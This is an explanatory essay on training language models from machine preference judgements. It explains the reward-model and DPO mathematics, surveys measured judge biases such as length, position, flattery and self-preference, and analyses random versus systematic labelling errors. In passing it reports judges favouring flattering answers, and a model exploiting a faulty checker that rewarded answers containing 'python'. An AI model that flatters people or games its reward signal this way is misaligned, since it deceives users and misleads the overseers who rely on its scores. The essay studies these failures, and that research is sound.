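# Do models trained on machine preference judgements inherit the judge's values or exceed them?

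## How a judge's verdicts train a model, and what inheriting and exceeding mean

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model on the verdicts of another language model. A developer takes a prompt, has a model write two answers to it, and asks a second model which answer is better. The developer then uses thousands of these verdicts to train a new model. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people give the verdicts, and much of its appeal is its lower cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

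The *judge* is the model whose verdicts serve as the training signal, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. Every judge has faults. It may favour long answers, miss certain kinds of mistake, or lean towards values that its developers would reject. A student that learns only from the verdicts may inherit all of these faults, but students sometimes turn out better than their judges. Following a single verdict from the judge to the student helps explain how either result is possible.

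### From a verdict to a trained model

One prompt in Lee and colleagues' experiments is a Reddit post by someone who adopted two kittens that had caught a parasite in the adoption agency's foster home. The poster wants to know whether the agency must refund the adoption fee. One candidate summary is detailed, mentioning that the agency refuses to pay vet bills and that the kittens were diagnosed with Giardia two days after the adoption. Another says in two short sentences that the kittens have a parasite and the poster would like the money back.

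The judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model, receives written instructions, the post and both summaries. The shortest instructions tell it that it is an expert rater and should output 1 or 2. A longer set defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers can also ask the judge to write an explanation first. Here, it wrote that the full summary was better because it was coherent and accurate, with good coverage. They then add this explanation to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=", and read off the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. Since the order of the summaries can sway the result, they repeat the procedure with the order reversed and average the two results. An average of, say, 0.6 for the full summary is a *preference label*, a verdict that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, here with a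 degree of confidence.

The label is probably bad. Lee and colleagues class the Giardia detail as a hallucination, so the judge praised the accuracy of a summary that contains a made-up fact. When they generated the judge's explanation with more randomness, the judge favoured the short summary instead, but its explanation wrongly attributed the Giardia detail to that summary. No later step checks the label against the post, and it joins tens of thousands of others in a dataset.

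From this dataset the developers train a *reward model*, a model that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that the labeller picks y₁. exp is the exponential function, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt does not change the probabilities. The kitten label of 0.6 corresponds to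 a lead of about 0.41 points for the full summary.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, by minimizing the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where E is the average over the dataset, y⁺ is the answer that the judge picked and y⁻ the one that it passed over. The loss is small when picked answers outscore rejected ones and grows when the order is wrong. Lee and colleagues kept the judge's confidence, so for them a 0.6 label counts six parts one way and four the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set these formulas out for human labellers, with r standing for people's hidden preferences. With a machine judge the algebra is the same, but what it recovers is the judge's preferences. The facts about the kittens do not enter into it.

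Now the student. Its training starts from an existing model, π₀, and pushes towards high scores while charging a price for moving away from the start:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The student is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The average E now runs over prompts and the student's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the price of moving. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the student among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the student from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution:

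π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": to get actual probabilities, divide by the sum of the right-hand side over all possible answers.

If the starting model is equally likely to write either kitten summary and can write nothing else, then with β = 1 the student writes the full summary 60 percent of the time, which matches the judge's confidence. With β = 0.1, it does so 98 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues' settings correspond to a β of about 0.05. Real training stops short of the formula's exact solution, but it can still turn a mild preference in the judge into a near-fixed habit in the student.

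The other factor, π₀, limits the judge's influence. An answer with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability, however high its score, so in the formula the judge only re-ranks what the starting model could already produce. The student's knowledge of kittens, parasites and English comes mostly from its earlier training on text, which is the main reason to think it need not be a copy of its judge.

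Developers can also train the student without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can be inverted to calculate an answer's score from the change in its probability since the start of training. The score is β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. Direct preference optimization puts this implied score into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the student directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the picked answer relative to the rejected one. One round of ordinary supervised training on the same verdicts replaces two stages.

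Another shortcut keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with the judge itself. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Using the judge directly addresses a weakness of reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as the student begins to write differently.

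### Where the practice came from, and how laboratories use it now

The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a model chose the less harmful of two answers under a written principle, while humans still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In 2023 direct preference optimization made training on pairs of answers much simpler. In work first circulated that year, Lee and colleagues found that people liked summaries from a student trained on machine labels about as much as summaries from one trained on human labels.

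By 2025 the practice was part of training leading models. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "leveraging the model itself to assist" as a key focus across fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It also mentions model-generated rewards alongside rewards for verifiable results.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese company StepFun trained a model. A verifier scores tasks with checkable results. For everything else, a reasoning model compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new one is better. The developers convert that confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate and use it as the reward. They evidently don't trust the judge completely, since they also subtract a penalty for length and give no reward to responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims.

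*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained scores its own answers, guided by written rubrics and a small number of human annotations. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. Because the judge and the student are the same network, the question becomes whether a model can correct itself.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long statement of the values it wants the model to have. Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on this data. People are still involved, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions paid workers who do "preference selection". *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and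 colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes reward models trained on millions of human judgements as the predominant way to align models with what users want. A current model may well have learned from both human and machine judgements.

### What counts as inheriting or exceeding

To tell whether a model inherits a judge's values or exceeds them, we first have to define the right verdict. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses two probabilities, one that people prefer the first answer and one that the judge does. The judge is biased wherever the two differ. Human preference is the *reference standard*, a measure independent of the judge that can be used to assess both the judge and the student. In mathematics, an answer key can be the reference standard.

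A student *inherits* from its judge when it repeats the judge's departures from the reference standard on new prompts. It *exceeds* its judge when it agrees with the reference standard more than the judge does on the same task. The last condition is easy to overlook, because in training the two models do different things: the judge picks and the student writes. Picking the better of two summaries may be easier than writing a good one. A student that writes better summaries than its judge could write has exceeded it as a writer, and may still be worse at picking. (The implied score from direct preference optimization offers one way to test a student at picking too.)

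A student model can inherit its judge's errors and still exceed the judge. Suppose that on 100 new pairs the judge contradicts the reference standard 20 times and the student 12 times, and that 10 of the student's 12 errors fall on pairs the judge also got wrong. The student exceeds the judge, matching the standard on 88 pairs to the judge's 80, but repeats half of the judge's errors. The overlap does not prove that the judge's verdicts caused those errors, because some pairs are hard for any model and two models with similar earlier training will share some faults anyway. A cleaner test is to train the same starting model on different labels and check whether the shared errors go away.

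Claims that a student "improved" tend to conflate comparisons with its judge, with an earlier version of itself, and with the same model trained on human labels. The scores below are invented, and each gives the percentage of cases in which a model agrees with the reference standard on the same test.

| Case | Student before training | Judge | Student after training | Same model trained on human labels |
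|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, strong judge | 55 | 80 | 68 | 66 |
| Strong student, weak judge | 70 | 62 | 76 | 84 |
| Strong student, misleading judge | 78 | 62 | 72 | 84 |

The weak student gains 13 points and scores slightly higher than the version trained on human labels, but it stays well below its judge. With the weak judge, the strong student beats both the judge and its earlier self, though it would have done better with human labels. In the bottom row, the judge's labels made the student worse. It still scores ten points above its judge, so a report that it exceeded the judge would be true, but it was already ahead before training began.

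Lee and colleagues' main results compare the student with its starting model and with a student trained on human labels. They also report that the judge's labels agreed with human labels 78 percent of the time, but this measures only the judge. In one run, the judge and the starting model were the same model, so in that case a student that writes better than its starting model also writes better than its judge.

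### Facts and values

The reference standard for the kitten post is fairly clear, because the post either mentions Giardia or does not. A judge that rewards the invention is wrong whatever anyone prefers. Values are harder because people disagree about them, so the result depends on which people are chosen. Sodhi and colleagues extracted written criteria from two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and one on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The criteria from the ordinary users' model favoured concrete results, even with minor inaccuracies, and a confident tone that accepted the user's premise. The criteria from the experts' model gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. Part of the gap arose because the two groups saw different prompts and answers. A student that politely disputes a user's premise might count as better than a judge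 that rewards agreement if the standard is the experts' preferences, but worse if it is the ordinary users'.

Knowing what people value is also different from acting on it. A student model might accurately predict which answer thoughtful people would endorse, yet write a different one when nobody asks for a prediction. Its earlier training on human writing plausibly gives it much of this knowledge, perhaps more than its judge has. Scores for correctness don't show whether training on a flawed judge's verdicts can turn that knowledge into better values than the judge's own.

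## Biases measured in machine preference labels

A judge that disagrees with people on one pair in five may be guessing on hard pairs, or it may be picking the longer answer whenever two answers are close. The disagreement rate is the same in both cases, but a student model trained on the judge's labels can learn to write longer answers and learns nothing from guesses. Researchers therefore look for the causes of wrong labels as well as counting them, which they can do before training a student.

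### Changing one attribute at a time

Researchers usually test a judge for bias with pairs of answers that people have already compared. After the judge picks the better answer in a pair, the researchers rewrite the pair so that one irrelevant attribute favours the worse answer, without changing the substance, and ask the judge again. If the judge now picks the worse answer, the attribute probably caused the change.

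In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test called JudgeBiasBench from 500 human-labelled answer pairs for each of 12 biases. For the stylistic biases, a Gemini model removed the relevant attribute from the better answer and added it to the worse one. In one example, an answer claiming that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 gains a citation to an invented handbook, the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. A stronger Gemini model then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers discarded pairs where it no longer agreed with the human label.

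Seven of the 12 biases concern style: length, citations, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone and concrete-looking detail. Two come from text around the answers, such as a claim that 90 percent of people prefer one of them. The rest are answer order and the writer's stated gender or race. The table gives the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. The last two rows are reward models, which score one answer at a time, so answer order doesn't apply to them.

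| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Flattery | Order | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 30.8 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | – | 11.4 |
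| Llama 8B Instruct RM-RB2 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 | – | 23.3 |

Prometheus is a small model that its developers fine-tuned specifically for judging, and it did worse than general-purpose models that simply received instructions.

The rates include some verdict changes that bias didn't cause. The quality check is itself a machine verdict, so some rewrites may have changed which answer was better. Judges also don't always give the same verdict when they see the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this inconsistency by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting the changes that repetition alone produced. On one set of everyday questions, five judges from 2026 changed between 2 and 9 percent of their verdicts when the prompt was simply repeated.

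### Answer order and examples in the prompt

Position bias, the best-known bias, is much smaller in newer judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, two judges from 2024 changed 37% and 21% of their verdicts beyond chance. None of the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed more than 6%.

The order of the answers still affects some judges on some tasks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released up to April 2026 and measured how far each judge's rate of picking the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. A small gap on one benchmark evidently doesn't carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was only 4 points on their chat questions, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which order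 affected Haiku's verdict, and on 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second.

The way researchers extract a judge's verdict can also inflate measured position bias. Lee and colleagues used next-token probabilities, which takes little compute. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that this method can overstate position bias by up to 42 points, because a judge that would have begun its response with something other than a verdict tends to default to the first answer when forced to choose.

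Verdicts that depend on the order of the two options are nearly worthless as labels. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where order made no difference, but on 47 to 51 percent of the pairs where it did. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, as with the kitten summaries, pulls such labels towards 0.5, where they have little effect on training.

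Developers often include a few worked examples in a judge's prompt, and the labels on those examples can also bias its judgements. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label answers about videos Yes or No. With three Yes examples and one No, it accepted 86 percent of the answers in one dataset, where people accepted 56.5 percent. In another dataset, it accepted 83 percent and people accepted 63.5 percent. With three No examples and one Yes, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of people's in both datasets. The researchers think the judge is already biased towards Yes and the No examples merely offset that bias. They tested only one small judge and one Yes-heavy set of examples, and the judge was not comparing pairs, but balancing the examples takes no extra work.

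### Length

Older judge models favored long answers. In JudgeBiasBench, lengthening the worse answer overturned two thirds of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts. By 2026 the preference had reversed in the five models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. All five scored padded answers lower, and often rejected the better answer because it was padded.

Models released in 2024 and 2025 differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on pairs of answers in which one contained filler. A score above zero meant a preference for the longer answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All four usually chose correctly between a complete answer and a truncated one.

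Norman and colleagues reported almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, including the same Llama and Gemini models. The results need not conflict. In ordinary pairs, the extra length is sometimes useful and sometimes padding, so a preference for padding may not show up in an overall correlation.

Reward models can be biased toward longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that DeBERTa, an older reward model, chose the correct solution to a maths problem 84 percent of the time when that solution was the wordy one, and 50 percent when it was the concise one. A newer reward model from the Allen Institute for AI had the opposite bias, choosing correctly 56 percent of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 81 percent when it was concise. A student model could therefore learn to be too wordy or too terse, depending on which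 reward model labelled its training data.

### Tone, jargon and flattery

Confident wording had little effect on the stronger judges in the table, but Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 react to emotional wording as strongly as earlier judges did. The team also tested typed decision models, which are cheap judges that output probabilities without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the accuracy of a typical model of this type from 99 to 42 percent. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer. An angry rewrite may also make an answer less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

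Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that both would carry traces of machine rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

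The models disagreed with the majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. Three general-purpose judges, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the flattering version 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Four reward models were close to people on flattery but disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. They disagreed only about 15 percent of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. Lukassen and colleagues did not test judges from 2026 for flattery or jargon bias, so their results don't show whether either has faded.

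### How a reward model can exaggerate its data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of the two answers used a list, people had picked that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn slight regularities in their data into strong preferences.

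The Bradley-Terry formula suggests how this might happen. Suppose answers with jargon win 54.4 percent of the time and a reward model learns nothing else. The bonus that best fits the data is

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18 points.

When two new answers differ only in jargon, the one with jargon now always scores higher. A 54 percent tendency in the labels has become a 100 percent preference if one counts only which answer scores higher, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. This way of counting may account for some of the exaggeration, since the lead is only 0.18 points. But a student trained on the scores still gets a reliable reward for jargon.

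A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the data matter. The researchers added pairs in which a good answer beats a worse one deliberately filled with jargon, flattery or one of the other features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with drops of 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. On flattery it rose by about 4 points, because the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did and the new data pushed them further. New labels can therefore change a reward model's preferences, although the original preferences may have come partly from its earlier training on text. The labels here recorded people's choices, but a reward model fits a machine judge's labels with the same formula and could magnify a slight bias in them just as easily.

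### Judges that differ in what they favour

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. They used regression, rather than rewriting answers, to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the other features stay the same. The entries below show this change in percentage points when a feature increases by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks changes that chance could plausibly explain.

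| Who compared the answers | More varied sources | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* |

Labels from Gemma would probably push a student towards longer answers, and labels from Skywork towards fewer citations. Hou and colleagues point out that a single accuracy figure would hide these differences. The two reward models in the JudgeBiasBench table were both right on 83 percent of the unaltered pairs, but one was twice as easy to mislead.

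The human preferences used as the reference standard also vary between datasets. In a second, much smaller dataset, people strongly preferred longer answers, by 21 points. They also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, which none of the four judges measurably did.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

Self-preference is hard to distinguish from good judgement, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes counting how often a judge picks its own wrong answer, then subtracting how often it picks a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

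*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that recent judges still favour their own answers. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, and the two GPT models did so most. One of these, Terra, placed its own answer above 93.7 percent of competitors, although it came second overall. Two Qwen models had the weakest answers in the panel and seldom put themselves first, but even they ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

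A judge's preference for its own outputs may depend on writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models grade selections instead of written text, which left little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. It returned when they labelled a selection as the judge's own, whether or not that was true. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias stronger for outputs that a judge recognised as its own.

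### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour its own style in a student's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the model that generates a student's training data can be related to the judge that later grades the student. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other through training, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

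In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. They did the same with a Qwen model.

The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If two equally good students each win 62 percent of the time when their own teacher judges and 38 percent when the other does, the average is 50 percent and the score is 12/50, or 24 percent. The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had nearly this score, at 23.6 percent. Leakage is common, but the students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none.

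Leakage stayed at 19 to 22 percent when the data came from a model that had been trained on the judge's outputs. It was 8.9 percent when the judge was closely related to the generator and 2.8 percent when the relation was more distant. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the students apart 82 percent of the time. In a later test, paraphrasing the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini, which suggests that much of it came from style.

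These students had copied whole answers. When Li and colleagues instead trained students on the models' preference labels, using direct preference optimization, leakage fell to 5.2 percent. Labels on other models' answers apparently pass on much less of a judge's style than its own writing does, though this comparison covers only one pair of students.

A developer who grades a student model with the judge that trained it can mistake inherited bias for improvement. If the judge overrates bullet points, the student learns to use them and wins more comparisons, though its answers may be no better by the reference standard. A model related to the judge may share the same bias. Human raters or an unrelated judge provide a fairer test, although unrelated models also share some errors.

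### Random and systematic errors

In training, a wrong label is a *random error* if it is unrelated to any feature the student can use to predict it, and a *systematic error* if it recurs with a recognisable kind of prompt or answer. A consistent bias in the judge can still produce random errors for the student if it depends on features the student can't use.

Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias among Norman and colleagues' judges, yet it gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time they repeated the test. The student's training data doesn't show which answer came first, so if the developer shuffles the order, the resulting errors fall on answers of every kind and are random to the student. If the developer always puts a new model's answers first, the same bias systematically favours or penalises that model's way of writing. Verdicts that change when the same test is repeated are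 also mostly random.

Errors that follow length, formatting, tone, jargon or flattery are systematic because these features are visible in the answers. When Zhou and colleagues added such features and the other cues in their test, 1,087 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts went from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the split was 384 to 291, much closer to the even split that noise would produce. Self-preference is systematic when one answer resembles the judge's writing more than the other does, but that difference is smaller when a single model wrote both. The errors from Yes-heavy examples would be random if the judge accepted bad answers of every kind equally often, which Ahmad and colleagues did not test.

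A judge's ignorance can also cause systematic errors, though Zhou and colleagues don't count it as bias. For example, a judge that can't do a certain kind of algebra will mislabel problems of that kind. Value leanings from pretraining would be systematic too, and tests for length or tone bias would not detect them.

A *blind spot* is a kind of case that the judge mostly gets wrong. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on pairs chosen so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. Even after averaging over both answer orders, the judges agreed with people only 45.6 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The judges' internal activations often contained the information missing from their verdicts. A small classifier trained on those activations agreed with people 84.6 percent of the time, and 68.6 percent after the researchers removed the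 influence of length and other surface features. A student trained only on the verdicts does not receive this information.

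## Why random labelling errors average out and systematic ones do not

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B. For each label, a judge takes a random person's choice and flips it 30 percent of the time, regardless of what the answers contain. A wins the label if the person prefers A and the judge doesn't flip the choice (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56), or if the person prefers B and the judge does flip it (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). A therefore wins 62 percent of the labels, which is less than 80 percent but still a majority.

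In general, let p be the true probability that people prefer A and η the probability of a flip. The probability that the label favours A is then

p̃ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use this equation as their model of a noisy dataset. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

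As long as η is below one half, both sides have the same sign, so the better answer still wins most verdicts. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they favour the worse answer.

Flips do increase the number of labels needed. They multiply A's lead over 50 percent by 1 − 2η, while the chance variation in an average of n labels shrinks only with the square root of n. Detecting the smaller lead just as reliably therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2, 6.25 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a version of direct preference optimization.

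Experiments with reward models are mostly consistent with random errors averaging out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend from clean labels persisted with a slightly looser fit. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the average score gap between better and worse answers for a DeBERTa reward model. Halving the gap for the larger Gemma 2 2B required swapping 33 percent.

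In the same experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels increased from none to half. Labels that are half wrong contain no preference for length or anything else, so the model's preference for longer answers must have come from elsewhere, perhaps its earlier training. Random errors can make a bias like this worse without teaching it, because they weaken the signal that would have limited it.

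### Two judges that are right 70 percent of the time

Take two judges that each pick the right answer in 70 percent of pairs. The first errs at random, as if it rolled dice before every verdict. If a developer asks it about the same pair 11 times and follows the majority, the chance of being right is the chance of at least six correct verdicts:

Σ C(11, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

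where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k verdicts out of 11. With 21 verdicts the figure is 97 percent.

The second judge is always wrong about the same 30 percent of cases, say those in which the worse answer cites an invented source. Eleven verdicts from this judge on the same case will be identical, so the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time, and 11,000 verdicts would do no better. A student model that learns these labels perfectly will also prefer answers with invented sources, and more labels will only make it more confident in that preference.

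Real judges fall between the two. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 for the dice-rolling judge, whose 11 votes count as 11, and 1 for the other judge, whose 11 votes count as one.

Repeated verdicts from a single model tend to share the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled each judge several times with some randomness and measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. On one benchmark, predictions of a majority vote's accuracy were typically off by about 8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than one point when they allowed for the correlation.

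Using different models as judges helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

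A student, however, is rarely trained on many labels for the same pair. It averages over different pairs that share a feature, such as an invented fact in one of the answers. A perfectly consistent judge, like the one with the strong position bias described earlier, can therefore still make errors that are effectively random for the student. For example, a judge might be wrong whenever the number of characters in the prompt ends in 3, 6 or 9. It would give the same verdict on a pair every time, but its errors would fall on 30 percent of pairs of every kind, so its labels would still favour accurate answers over invented ones 70 percent of the time. The errors would be systematic only for a student that could detect the character count, so the features a student represents partly determine which errors it can learn.

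Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which mark single answers right or wrong instead of comparing two, shows the same contrast. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40 percent of its questions still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a maths test, compared with 76 percent under correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent.

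Random errors sometimes do more harm than the formula predicts. It predicts only slower learning, but a Llama model in the first of those studies collapsed when 30 percent of its rewards were reversed.

### Errors that depend on the case

Judges err more often on some cases than on others. If the flip rate varies from case to case but is the same in both directions, the derivation still holds for each case separately, and the better answer wins wherever the rate is below one half. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, describe this with a quantity they call relative signal strength:

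(p̃(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½), or zero if that is negative

For uniform flips it equals 1 − 2η. It is zero in a blind spot, where the labels mostly favour the wrong answer.

Zhu and colleagues then ask how well any method can do if it sees nothing except n noisy labels. Let ε be the share of cases where the signal strength is no higher than some level κ. With two options, the worst-case error, over and above what is unavoidable even with clean labels, is at least roughly

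ε/2 + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. More labels shrink the second term and leave the first alone. The first term is what a learner would lose by guessing on the weak cases. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit, with ε in place of ε/2, so a cleverer algorithm gains little in the worst case. The limit does assume that the learner has no other source of knowledge. A pretrained language model has one.

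Im and Grigas (2023) similarly show, in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, that when flips depend on the case and on which label is correct, noisy labels are not enough without clean examples or strong assumptions. One-sided flips are especially damaging because they can overturn a majority even when the judge is usually right. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the concise answer in some kind of pair, and the judge flips 40 percent of those preferences but never flips one for the wordy answer. The concise answer then wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the verdicts. The judge has misreported only 24 percent of people's choices, yet the student learns that wordy answers are better. With this judge, the concise answer keeps its majority only if more than 83 percent of people prefer it.

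Small errors matter too if they recur. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a verdict whose probability shifts from 50 to 53 percent. If the shift recurs across a class of prompts, training can magnify it in the same way as the slight preference for jargon described earlier. With β at 0.05 and two answers that started out equally likely, the student would write the favoured one 92 percent of the time.

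Labels can have a high error rate even if the wrong label is rarely the most likely one. Zhu and colleagues used a set of everyday images in which people had mislabelled 40 percent of the pictures, but the researchers estimate that the wrong label was the most likely one for at most 4 percent. A simple classifier trained on the noisy labels, using features from a pretrained image model, was right on 95.7 percent of test images. Each picture had ten possible labels, so the mistakes could be spread across nine wrong ones. A preference label has only one wrong option, so errors can more easily add up to a majority.

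Not every consistent error does harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings and found that a systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected the models' accuracy. Presumably the shift changes the numbers but not which answers are rated higher.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

A large enough network can memorize every label in its training data, including the wrong ones. It would then reproduce random errors instead of averaging them out, at least on the pairs it has seen. The order in which networks learn often prevents this.

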